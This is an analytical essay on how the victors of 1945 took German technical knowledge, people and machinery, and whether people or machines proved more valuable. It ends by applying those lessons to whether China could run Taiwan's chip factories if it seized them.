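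About 1,000 Germans came to work in Britain, according to Knowles, but few went to civilian industry. O'Reagan, citing Carl Glatt's long study of the British programme, reports that the chemical industry received 93, including four in dyestuffs, and the car industry received eight. Glatt finds that trade unions and their political allies largely kept German technicians off the shop floor, where they would have been most useful. The Darwin Panel was a sensible answer to the weakness of the reports, but it was too small to have much effect on British industry as a whole.

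### French trainees in German laboratories

French officials had less faith in moving either papers or people. In March 1946 the economics ministry's office for German affairs argued that scientists taken out of Germany would become "practically sterile", because they would lose the colleagues and contacts their work depended on and would recover only after making new ones in France. The head of FIAT's French counterpart agreed, pointing out that researchers worked in teams.

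The policy of leaving Germans in place applied mainly to civilian research, but the French armed services brought many to France. By November 1946 the armaments ministry had brought in about 800 technical staff, and over the years it hired at least 123 people who had worked at Peenemünde. Oestrich's engine group also moved to France.

For civilian work, the national research centre, CNRS, proposed placing French trainees in German laboratories. The trainees would complete their scientific education and report on what the Germans were doing, so that France could stop any research it considered dangerous. Officials argued about how old the trainees should be. One official wanted only fully trained people, because younger ones might pick up things besides techniques. They compromised on people partway through their training.

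The trainees were poor spies. By March 1947 officials had heard that the Germans saw them as agents of the occupation and told them nothing confidential, so the trainees learned little. By October a French general had concluded that the scheme had no real value as a means of control, but the placements continued. CNRS's own mission in Germany spent more and more of its time trying to get equipment for French laboratories. This became difficult when the finance ministry made the laboratories pay 80 percent of the world price for equipment they had expected to get free.

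Later accounts rate the French method more highly. The Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021), in its summary of an interview with O'Reagan, calls the French efforts fruitful and the American and British reports relatively ineffective. O'Reagan's dissertation more cautiously suggests that later trainees, who had no intelligence duties, made useful contacts, and that shared laboratories helped French and German industries work together. The French had considered moving one laboratory deep into France, but it stayed near the border and became a joint research institute at Saint-Louis. This longer-term benefit is plausible, but French and German companies had many other reasons to cooperate by the 1950s. There is better evidence, from the scheme's first years, that placing people inside a laboratory achieves little if their hosts do not trust them.

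### When documents were enough

The western Allies both copied documents and recruited people. Mick, who holds that they relied mainly on documents, is right that documents were important but exaggerates how much the western Allies differed from the Soviet Union in recruiting people. The Americans, British and French took about 2,400 specialists in total, not far short of the roughly 3,000 Mick counts on the Soviet side, though the counts cover different periods and kinds of staff.

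Written material was most useful to people who were already good at the work. Investigators from the Koppers Company, an American engineering firm, judged German oil refining considerably behind American practice, but thought the results of German experiments were worth copying because using them could save some time. Koppers already knew how to run a refinery, so a table of results was enough.

Boeing's aerodynamicists could use the German data on swept wings, and Riehl's uranium chemists could use a published account of the ether process, because both groups already knew their fields well. A company that knew little about a process needed far more help, which may explain why Courtaulds got so little from a visit and a report.

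With the Magnetophon, a German tape recorder, able engineers had an actual machine to work from. Jack Mullin, a US Army signals officer, posted two of the recorders home in pieces with 50 reels of tape. The Californian company Ampex was selling its own version by 1948. The recorder was small enough to take apart, and American electronics companies already understood most of what was inside it.

Historians disagree about how far these successes extended. Cassidy credits the programme with enabling American engineers to make full use of aerospace and chemical technologies they had lacked. But the historian Raymond Stokes, whose essay on the chemical industry O'Reagan cites, found that forced transfers fulfilled neither Allied hopes nor German fears. O'Reagan thinks this was even truer of many other industries. American companies often reported disappointment with what they had seen, and O'Reagan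 argues that they mainly discovered how far ahead American industry already was. Knowing that there was nothing to learn from German work in a field could save money on research, but such savings are almost impossible to measure.

### The ten-billion-dollar estimate

In early 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States and Britain of taking about 10 billion dollars in hidden reparations through German patents and technical knowledge. State Department officials called the figure "fantastic". The two governments admitted taking the material, but said they had published the results and that the Soviet Union had bought them.

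The American historian John Gimbel revived the figure of 10 billion dollars in his 1990 book *Science, Technology, and Reparations*. He showed that American agencies had taken knowledge from almost every German industry, which made it misleading for American diplomats to contrast American restraint with Soviet looting. He admitted that he could not value this knowledge any more precisely than others had, but thought the figure was "probably not far from the mark".

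Neither man's figure seems to rest on a published calculation. Ten billion dollars was the amount the Soviet Union had asked for itself at Yalta, which suggests that Molotov chose the number to show that the western powers had already collected a similar share. The figure is nearly eight times the common German estimate for all the plants dismantled in the western zones. It could still be right, since an idea can be worth more than a factory, but a claim this large needs better evidence than the number of reports and investigators.

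O'Reagan makes two objections to attempts to value the takings. First, copying a document differs from removing a lathe, because the German company kept the information. If it had spent a million marks on an experiment, an American company did not gain a million marks by filing a copy of the results. The American company gained only if its staff understood and used them. Second, many investigators found little of interest. Both are good reasons to reject any estimate based on what the research had cost the Germans.

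German companies could still lose a great deal. A rival that read about a secret process could use it to compete with the company that invented it, and from 1945 to 1949 Germans could not register new patents in Germany in the usual way. O'Reagan argues that the losses cannot have been severe enough to prevent West Germany's rapid recovery. This does not show how much the United States gained, since it could have gained a lot from a report without doing much harm to the company described.

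Soviet behaviour was also inconsistent. In March 1947 the state newspaper *Pravda* called the BIOS reports so inadequate that they were worthless, while the Soviet embassy was buying them. British officials, who had privately made much the same criticism, replied that only 321 of their 2,694 final reports were classified. If the published reports had been worth billions, the Soviet Union was getting them very cheaply. Molotov could answer that the real value lay in the people and the secret reports, but then most of the published reports should not count towards his total.

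Malone quotes O'Reagan's concession that anyone who wants to argue for an enormous American gain can find plenty of evidence. Such evidence exists for particular technologies, such as rockets and tape recorders. But nobody has shown how to add up the gains, or how much sooner American companies got each technology than they would have on their own. Gimbel was right that the takings were significant, but the $10 billion figure is best treated as a political claim he found plausible.

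### Know-how in contracts and patent law

A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for a limited time in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The description is supposed to let a skilled reader reproduce the invention, but it often leaves out the exact settings and working habits that make a process profitable. A company that buys the right to use a patent may therefore still be unable to make the product.

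In the 1950s and early 1960s, more and more international companies signed know-how agreements to deal with this. The seller typically handed over drawings and operating instructions, trained the buyer's staff and sent engineers to help start the plant. The buyer paid a fee and promised secrecy, because no patent protected the know-how if it leaked. At first companies usually combined these agreements with patent licences, but increasingly they used the agreements instead of licences. The agreements were a commercial version of what British chemical manufacturers had wanted from BIOS, except that the seller had a reason to make the process work.

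British politicians also began to discuss know-how. In 1947 Viscount Swinton still felt the need to define the term for the House of Lords as an American expression. In 1956 Sir Lionel Heald asked the Commons to amend a bill on restrictive trade practices because companies by then commonly attached know-how agreements to their patent licences. According to Malone, the share of American law review articles using "technical know-how" rose from zero in 1940 to 0.15 percent in 1950 and 0.35 percent in 1970.

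In Germany, British occupation officials wanted to reopen the patent office partly for Britain's benefit. Some Germans were hiding inventions because they had no way to protect them. The officials expected German inventors to license their work to British companies once patents were in force, so that a steady flow of ideas would replace the seizures. Parliament passed a new patent act in 1949 after years of debate, but it left the structure of the British patent system much as it was.

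O'Reagan argues that the investigators' frustrations in Germany helped create the new interest in know-how. But industrialists had known the limits of patents since at least the First World War. During that war the American government seized German chemical patents and passed them to the Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American companies. The companies could not make good dyes from the patents alone, and around 1921 Du Pont hired several chemists away from Bayer in Germany. Viscount Maugham cited the Chemical Foundation's experience in the House of Lords in 1948 when he questioned how useful patents were. A British law of 1907 had already required foreign companies to use their British patents in Britain, partly to bring in German skills. Several German companies opened small factories, then closed them when they saw that the Board of Trade was not enforcing the law.

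American officials also knew about the problem before they began. In September 1944 the acting head of the War Production Board complained that nobody had tried to obtain German know-how, which he said only engineers on the spot could acquire. A month later the government put "know-how" in the orders for the committee that would send industrial investigators to Germany. But many officials used the word loosely to mean any technical detail, and some believed a good report could contain it.

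The experience in Germany therefore probably spread an old lesson to many more companies and officials. Other changes had a similar effect. American courts and regulators were enforcing competition law more strictly, which made patents less useful to large companies, and more businesses were running factories in several countries. O'Reagan accepts that these causes mattered too, and we cannot tell how much each contributed from the growing use of a phrase in law reviews.

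## Were people or machines worth more?

In the first few years after the war, captured machines and materials were often as useful to the victors as captured people. Over decades, people were usually worth more, as long as they had equipment, passed on their skills, and worked for a government or company that wanted what they produced. The main reason is that a country could usually buy or build another lathe sooner than it could train another team of engine designers.

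### The cases side by side

The German cases are only weak evidence for this answer, because the victors rarely took people or machines alone. In the table, "improved" means the receiver later made something clearly better than what it had taken.

| Case | What the receiver got | What it already had | Result | Improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2, United States | Leading designers, documents, parts for about 100 missiles | Strong industry, little experience of large rockets | Redstone in 1953, later the Saturn V | Yes |
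| V-2, Soviet Union | Parts, drawings, German workshops, few leading designers | Good theory, little practice | Soviet copy in 1948 | Yes |
| Jumo 004 and BMW 003, Soviet Union | Engines, parts, at least one senior specialist | Large aircraft industry | Jet fighters in 1946 | Slightly |
| Turboprops, Kuibyshev | 662 specialists and machine tools | Alloys, inexperienced young engineers | NK-12 engine | Yes |
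| Nene, Soviet Union | Purchased engines, no drawings or designers | Practice in copying German jets | Mass production by 1949 | Yes |
| Atar, France | About 200 engineers under contract | Aircraft industry that had lost five years | Engine for most French combat aircraft | Yes |
| Uranium, Soviet Union | At least 200 tons of oxide, 14 specialists | Able physicists, almost no uranium | Perhaps a year saved | Yes, the process |
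| Zeiss, Oberkochen | 84 staff, some machines, later hundreds of workers | Nothing (a new company) | New microscopes in 1950 | Yes |
| Zeiss, Krasnogorsk | Jena machinery, German trainers | Able designers, unreliable glass | Copied instruments from 1947 | Partly |
| Contax, Kiev | Production line, drawings, German technicians | Existing state factory | Cameras in 1947 | Little |
| Paper mill, Dobrush | 783 wagonloads of machinery | Sheds with earth floors | 654 wagonloads still in store in 1951 | No |
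| Technical reports, Britain | About 1,900 non-military reports | Varied by company | Few processes that companies could introduce | Rarely |
| Baade 152, East Germany | Returning specialists with jet experience | Few suppliers, no sure buyers | Cancelled in 1961 | No |

What the receiver took is a poor predictor of the result in the last column. Soviet engineers improved the Nene without help from its designers, while Baade's experienced team in East Germany could not build an airliner that anyone would buy. Nearly all the receivers that succeeded had other capable engineers working on the product and someone who kept paying for the next version.

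Occasionally machines or people alone were enough. The Nene engine came without its makers, and Zippe rebuilt his centrifuge in Virginia largely from memory. In both cases the recipients had worked on similar machines for years.

The Kiev camera is harder to explain, because Arsenal had German machinery and teachers but barely changed the design. Soviet customers had few other cameras to choose from, so the factory probably had little reason to improve it.

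Historians have also written most about the successes, and nobody can test how von Braun's team would have done in Moscow. Two economic studies come closer to an experiment, because the departments and factories studied had no control over what they lost or received.

### Universities that lost scientists or buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared two losses to science in Germany and Austria. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings.

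The losses varied greatly between departments, as Waldinger explains in the 2012 version of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians and none of its physicists. Allied air forces never listed universities as targets, and they aimed so badly that it was largely chance whether they hit the chemistry or the physics building. To test whether output fell further in the departments that had lost more, Waldinger counted the papers that 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics published in leading journals at seven dates between 1926 and 1980.

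Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output was still lower in 1980. Losing 10 percent of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect had gone by 1961. A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from the average. If their output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of buildings would move it only to the 48th.

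Losing scientists did lasting damage because good scientists attract other good ones, and departments that had lost leading figures hired weaker people afterwards. Losing a scientist in the top 5 percent cut a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Bombed departments, by contrast, were if anything slightly ahead of undamaged ones by 1970, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better facilities.

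The fourfold gap in the short run is less certain than the difference in how long the effects lasted. A university could move its chemists into an undamaged building, so Waldinger also measured the damage to all of a university's science buildings instead of one department's. The effect of losing 10 percent then rose from 0.05 to 0.11. Correcting for errors in the damage records raised it to 0.13, and with that correction departments had still not recovered in 1961, though by 1970 they had recovered on every measure.

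Two other details weaken the comparison. The dismissed physicists made up 15 percent of the profession but had received 64 percent of the citations to papers published before 1933, so losing them was worse than losing average physicists. Bombing hurt mathematics as much as chemistry, although mathematicians have little need for laboratories. This suggests that damage to buildings is only a rough guide to how much equipment a department lost.

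The main limitation here is that Waldinger measured what the universities lost, which may differ from what another country gained. University science also needed less machinery than a rocket factory did. Waldinger (2012) warns in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* that research has since come to depend much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

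Still, the universities bear out Kliefoth's remark about lost scientists better than Zeiss does, because Jena had kept most of its workforce.

### Steel plants with and without teachers

A similar test for factories comes from China. Just after the war, the Soviet army stripped Japanese-built plants in Manchuria, much as it was stripping eastern Germany, and the steel industry there lost at least half its capacity. But in the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with copies of whole Soviet factories, known as the 156 Projects, and experts to train the staff. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed 304 of the steel plants until 2000.

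Each plant was supposed to get new Soviet machines and about three years of training. Both usually came late, and in the meantime the plants ran on old Chinese equipment. In July 1960, as the Chinese and Soviet governments fell out, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

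Luck played a large part in which Chinese steelworks received Soviet equipment and training. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each due to get a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan before it left the Soviet Union. The Soviet experts arrived late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. An American economist who visited in the early 1960s found good steel and systematic quality control at Baotou, but found workers at Tangshan copying Soviet products "without thinking" and scrapping a great deal.

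Giorcelli and Li found that plants in the three groups had similar output and workforces before the transfers, and that their output had followed the same trend for five years.

For the first two years, the plants with new machines but no training made no more steel than those with neither. Their lead peaked at 12 percent after seven years, and after 20 years it was too small to distinguish from chance. The plants that also had training were 8 percent ahead of the machines-only plants after two years, 19 percent ahead after 20 and 49 percent ahead after 40.

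Some of the early gain came from simple routines. Soviet experts taught the staff preventive maintenance and how to measure the composition of molten iron in two minutes instead of 50, so they could correct a batch while they were still making it. The training mattered more once the Soviet furnaces were out of date. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China could get little from abroad, plants whose staff had been trained were more likely to adopt two new techniques, blowing oxygen through the iron and casting steel continuously. They also ran their own schools for technicians. Plants that got only machines were no more likely to modernise than plants that got neither machines nor training.

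No plant received training alone, so the study cannot show what the teachers would have achieved without the machines. It addresses only how much training adds to new equipment, which is a narrower question than whether people or machines are worth more.

The conditions were also much better than in occupied Germany. The teachers came from an ally to explain the machines that the plants were receiving, which were new and came with blueprints. Much of the machinery that the Soviet Union took from Germany was older or incomplete. Much of the Japanese equipment that China was due as reparations was also damaged in dismantling, transport or the civil war. The 12 percent gain from machines alone may therefore be larger than the gain from a typical captured plant.

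China was also a command economy until at least the 1980s, and Giorcelli and Li accept that this limits how far their results apply elsewhere. All 304 plants survived until 2000, however badly they performed. In a market economy, the weaker ones might have closed or hired staff from the better ones.

*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) helps with both problems, since it covers a market economy, Italy, and includes firms that received training without new machines. Under an American aid programme in the 1950s, some Italian firms sent managers to the United States for training and others got advanced American machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded firms that had hoped to take part, which created a comparison group. Giorcelli found that the firms with trained managers kept improving for at least fifteen years, while the gains from machines levelled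 off. Training and machines worked better together than separately. But all these firms already had equipment, so the study did not test the value of trained people without machines.

### Why replacement matters

People can be worth more than machines in the long run even if machines matter nearly as much to production, as a hypothetical factory shows. Its output is K^0.4 × H^0.6, where K is machines and H is know-how, each as a share of what the factory originally had, so output starts at 1. Losing 10 percent of the machines would cut output by about 4 percent, and losing 10 percent of the know-how would cut it by about 6 percent.

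Country A captures nearly all the machines and little of the know-how. Country B captures most of the know-how and few of the machines.

| | K | H | Output | Output if each input is indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| B at first | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| A after doubling its know-how | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| B after buying machines | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.8 |

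The two countries start with almost the same output. B then buys machines until it has as many as A, and its output rises to 0.84. A cannot buy know-how as easily. If it spends the same years training people and doubles its know-how, its output reaches only 0.55. If A could hire a trained workforce as quickly as B buys machines, its output would also reach 0.84.

Machines and know-how are complements in this factory, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. B's new machines add 0.49 to its output, but the same machines would add only 0.21 in a country with A's know-how. It is therefore more useful to ask how much worse off a country would have been without the designers or without the machine tools, and for how long. Asking what percentage of a rocket came from each is pointless.

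The last column of the table is for a factory in which extra machines cannot make up for missing know-how at all, nor extra know-how for missing machines. Output then equals whichever input is scarcer. B starts with half of A's output because it has so few machines, but it still overtakes A once it has bought more. Some chemical plants may be close to this, because they produce nothing if they lack one essential vessel or a crew that knows the process.

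If B cannot buy machines, the result reverses. B stays at 0.35, or at 0.1 in the stricter factory, and A pulls ahead as it trains people. The Soviet Union was close to this position in 1945, so it had a better reason than the United States to take machines.

But skilled people can end a shortage of machines by building more. China's steel plants could buy almost nothing from the West before 1978, and the ones that replaced their Soviet furnaces were those with trained staff.

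The exponents, like the factory, are invented. Swapping them, so that machines matter more, gives A 0.49 and B only 0.23 at the start, but B still reaches 0.86 after buying machines. With exponents of 0.2 for machines and 0.8 for know-how, roughly the ratio between Waldinger's two short-run effects, B leads from the start by 0.53 to 0.27.

B also has to keep its know-how. If the captured specialists go home without training anyone, and H drops to 0.2, B's output falls to 0.37, where A began. The Soviet ministries avoided this at Kuibyshev by having a whole class of young engineers work alongside the Germans.

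### Selection and coercion

The victors chose people much more carefully than machines. The US Army had a list of wanted rocket scientists with von Braun at the top, while Soviet crews sometimes took whatever equipment they could remove. Comparing von Braun with a rusting paper mill therefore makes people look more valuable than they were on average. It would be fairer to compare the Redstone team with the German machine tools at the Minsk lorry works, or the paper mill with the scientists whom the Americans left idle in Bavarian and Hessian villages.

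The specialists also had some choice. Hagmann notes that some turned down American invitations because they wanted to rebuild research in Germany. Of six former Zeiss employees who went to the United States, two returned after a few years, including Georg Joos, the company's former head of research. Alexander Smakula, who had invented anti-reflective coatings for lenses, was one of the four who stayed. He had first been on a British list, and the Americans got him in exchange for another crystal specialist. Histories of Paperclip naturally focus on people like Smakula, who became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Hagmann argues that historians should also study those who went home.

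The United States recruited the stronger group of German rocket scientists, but the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. After Sputnik, the comedian Bob Hope joked that the Soviets' "German rocket scientists were better than our German rocket scientists", although the last Germans had left Gorodomlya almost four years before the launch.

Coercion reduced what captured people were worth. Mick found that Soviet managers could force the deported Germans to work but not to invent. A seized lathe, by contrast, works equally well for any owner. Scientists who were free to work as they liked in their new country give some idea of how much was lost. Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* summarises a study of chemists who fled to the United States from the Nazis. After 1933 American inventors took out at least 31 percent more patents a year in the émigrés' fields than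 they otherwise would have, judging by patents in the fields of other German chemists. The figure counts only patents by Americans, so the émigrés must have influenced many other inventors.

The Germans on Gorodomlya could hardly have had such an effect, since the Soviet authorities kept them away from most of their Soviet colleagues. But the comparison exaggerates the harm done by coercion, because the deported specialists had less than eight years to make a difference, much of it under suspicion, while the refugees had decades. Deported Germans at Kuibyshev still produced a very good engine, so people forced to work could still do valuable work when they had a factory, colleagues and a reason to finish.

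Further evidence comes from the immigration quotas that the United States introduced in the 1920s, which exempted scientists but still discouraged those born in eastern and southern Europe from coming. Moser, Parsa and San (2025) found a large and lasting fall in American innovation in the fields where scientists from those regions had been strong. The quotas did not take away any machines, so this finding supports the view that people were worth more, at least people who would have come by choice.

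### Budgets and the receiver's own engineers

Some of the success that people credit to captured specialists was due to funding. Von Braun's group achieved little at Fort Bliss but a great deal at Huntsville, where it had more money and largely the same engineers.

The United States also spent heavily on its own research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the government set up in 1941, directed work on radar, medicine and the first atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Inventing the Endless Frontier*, studied how this wartime effort affected later innovation. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) summarises their finding that the effects lasted through the 1970s. American technology would therefore have advanced quickly after 1945 even if no Germans had come, so Paperclip should not be credited with all the progress in the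 fields its recruits joined.

Money was only part of the explanation, because it could not buy experience quickly. The Soviet government gave its jet engine factories high priority, but they still benefited from having a Nene to copy. France paid for the Atar for years before the engine entered service, but France would have started further back without Oestrich's group.

The receiver's existing knowledge and industry also affect which kind of prize it needs. Koppers could use a table of results, while companies that knew less needed a teacher. But a country with very little industry may be unable to use a teacher either, as Egypt found with Brandner.

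Foreign specialists were therefore probably worth most to recipients that had factories and trained engineers but had missed several years of work in a particular field. Soviet missile engineers in 1945 and the French aircraft industry after the occupation were both in this position.

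## What the record implies for a captured chip factory

China's chip industry is in a similar position today. It has trained engineers and many factories, but export controls prevent it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. China also claims Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Analysts ask what China would gain if it invaded the island and seized those factories. The German cases are only a partial guide, because a modern chip factory depends on foreign suppliers far more than almost anything the victors took in 1945.

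### How much production is in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's AI processors. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) estimates that Taiwan has over 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. About 87 percent of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan.

That estimate may already be slightly too high. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had "2-nanometre" chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. (These names label successive generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) But launching a chip is much easier than making it in TSMC's quantities. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the market among companies that only make chips for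 others in the second quarter of 2026.

TSMC is also expanding in Arizona, where it announced another 100 billion dollars of investment on 4 December 2026. This could bring its total there to 365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). But factories take years to build. In January 2026 the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expected less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029 (bne IntelliNews, 2026, *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected*). Taiwan's government also wants the newest technology to stay on the island (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*).

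### What the factory needs

Making an advanced chip takes about a thousand steps. Machines lay thin films on a disc of silicon, print patterns on them with light and etch the patterns into the films, over and over. If each step ruined one chip in 10,000, about 90 percent of the chips would survive all thousand steps, but if each ruined one in 1,000, only 37 percent would. A small loss of skill can therefore ruin most of a factory's output, and engineers spend much of their time tracing tiny faults.

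Each of the factory's needs has a rough counterpart in Germany.

| What a chip factory needs | Nearest German case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who know the process | Rocket, engine and Zeiss specialists | The knowledge is spread over far more people |
| Recipes and production data | Technical reports and drawings | The data fit particular machines and keep changing |
| Lithography machines | Machine tools from Jena | Only one company makes the most advanced ones |
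| Service and spare parts | Platinum crucibles for Jena's crystal laboratory | Many of the makers are abroad and could refuse |
| Pure gases and chemicals | Uranium oxide, optical glass | Stocks run out, and some spoil within months |
| Power | Coal for the Volkswagen works | Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel |
| Customers' designs | Buyers for the Baade 152 | Foreign customers could withhold new designs |

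The lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, are the hardest to replace. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, with mirrors from Zeiss. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components, or about 700,000 including the parts inside its subsystems. The components come from about 5,000 suppliers. They are difficult to make, but getting them to work together is harder, because the heat and vibration from one can disturb another.

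ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories around the world. Each trains for almost a year before working on a machine alone. One engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and caught a failure that would have stopped the machine. British chemical manufacturers had failed to get this kind of tacit knowledge from written reports.

The chemicals are specialised too. A few companies, mostly Japanese, supply nearly all the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. Engineers have to test a new resist with the machine and the rest of the process before a factory can use it, so another chemical company could not supply a substitute right away.

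### Moving the process to Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site gives some idea of how much a chip factory depends on its people, even with new machines and willing suppliers. About half of its roughly 2,200 employees in late 2024 had come from Taiwan, according to a newspaper report cited by the technology news site 9to5Mac. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went on three-year postings that are now ending, and TrendForce expects the shortage of skilled staff to continue (*TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout*, 2026). In 2021, TSMC also sent American engineers to Taiwan for 18 months of training. Wccftech, another technology site, reports that TSMC later planned to send more of them to learn the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes, which are newer than the 4-nanometre process used at its first Arizona plant.

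The transfer to Arizona worked: in October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division said that the yield, the share of chips that are usable, was about 4 percentage points higher there than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2024). Patel and colleagues give two reasons why this was less surprising than it sounded. TSMC had been making 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan for over two years, so its engineers had already solved most of the problems. Arizona's first chips were also only about 1 square centimetre, while a plant in Taiwan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 8 square centimetres. If random flaws averaged one for every 10 square centimetres, about 90 percent of the small chips would have none, compared with about 45 percent of the large ones.

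The Arizona factory still depended on Asia for many materials and much of its engineering. When a gas supplier's equipment failed, impure gas reached the factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas systems, and one of its executives says the company can get anything it needs within an hour.

TSMC had done worse with an earlier American plant, WaferTech, which it set up in Washington State in 1996. The plant took four years to run normally, and even then its profit margin on identical products was 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan. Both American plants had the cooperation of TSMC's managers and suppliers, which an invader could not count on.

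An invader would have one advantage over TSMC in Arizona, though, because it would not need to move anything. It would probably leave the factories and their workers in place, as the Soviets did with their joint-stock companies in eastern Germany. It would then have both the people and the machines, if they survived the fighting, but its greatest weakness would be the factories' dependence on imports.

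### China's own lithography machines

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed in early 2025. Former engineers from the Dutch company ASML built it by studying the company's machines and using second-hand parts. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

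The project recruits retired ASML engineers who were born in China, some of whom work under false names. In 2019 China began to offer semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (about 420,000 to 700,000 dollars). The laboratory salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus.

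Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China could already buy older ASML equipment at auction, so parts alone were apparently not enough. Even with the veterans' help, the prototype was far larger than ASML's machine and lagged behind it, mainly because the laboratory could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

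The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China could be much faster because it knows the method works and has former ASML staff to help, but ASML's experience is a good reason to doubt the official target.

The 2026 coverage describes slow progress. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips in August. In October a Shanghai start-up presented a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts. With a weaker source, each exposure takes longer, so the machine prints fewer wafers an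 hour.

China has made more progress with the previous generation, immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) describes China's output of these machines as mass production, but the plan was for about five a year, compared with ASML's 130. ASML and Nikon were selling such machines in the 2000s.

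These results fall between the extremes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once saw little chance that a Chinese company would make an EUV machine in the foreseeable future, citing ASML's decades of experience and the tacit knowledge of its staff. The forecast now looks too confident, since a prototype exists, but CSET was right about why the work would be hard.

### Could a seized factory keep running?

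Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable" (eeNews Europe, *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC 'not operable', says chairman*). In a longer extract on Bulunews, he explains that the factories need a constant connection to Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, parts, software and fault diagnosis. Liu had an interest in making an invasion look pointless, but what is known about the machines supports his claim.

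Some Americans have proposed destroying Taiwan's chip factories if China invades. A 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal recommended threatening this to deter an invasion. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared destroying the factories to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the threat would hardly deter China, which wanted Taiwan long before the island had chip factories, and would make the Taiwanese trust the United States less. Its main argument is that foreign governments could stop the factories by barring their companies from supplying and servicing the machines. Taiwan's security bureau has also seen no need to destroy the factories, according to Tom's Hardware.

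This argument is convincing with regard to production. A seized factory would probably decline over months rather than stop on the first day, unless the fighting had damaged it or cut its power. Its engineers could use up stocks of resist and take parts from some machines to repair others, much as the Soviets searched Nordhausen for missile parts. TechSpot reports that Chinese chipmakers have upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand modules, so they have some practice at this. But no customer in China has bought an EUV machine, so the people best able to keep one running without ASML would be TSMC's staff and any ASML engineers caught on the island.

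Refusing service would also work only if several governments kept to it while their own economies ran short of chips. Patel and colleagues cite an official American estimate that the 2021 chip shortage, which mostly affected older types, cost the United States alone about 240 billion dollars. After losing Taiwan's output, some countries might be tempted to trade spare parts for chips. When the United States halted deliveries from the western zones in 1946, it gained little leverage over the Soviet Union, which could take more from its own zone. China has no comparable substitute for ASML, so refusing service would be much more effective than the 1946 halt if the refusal lasted.

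The refusal would also leave the machines in China's hands. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author claims 30 years of experience in lithography, raises this problem about machines that China already owns. A bill before the US Senate would end the servicing of roughly 350 immersion machines there. *Lithography War* argues that Chinese engineers would then be free to take them apart and could collect their operating data, which even the factories that use them cannot normally see. The author considers this data more valuable than the hardware because ASML uses it to improve its designs.

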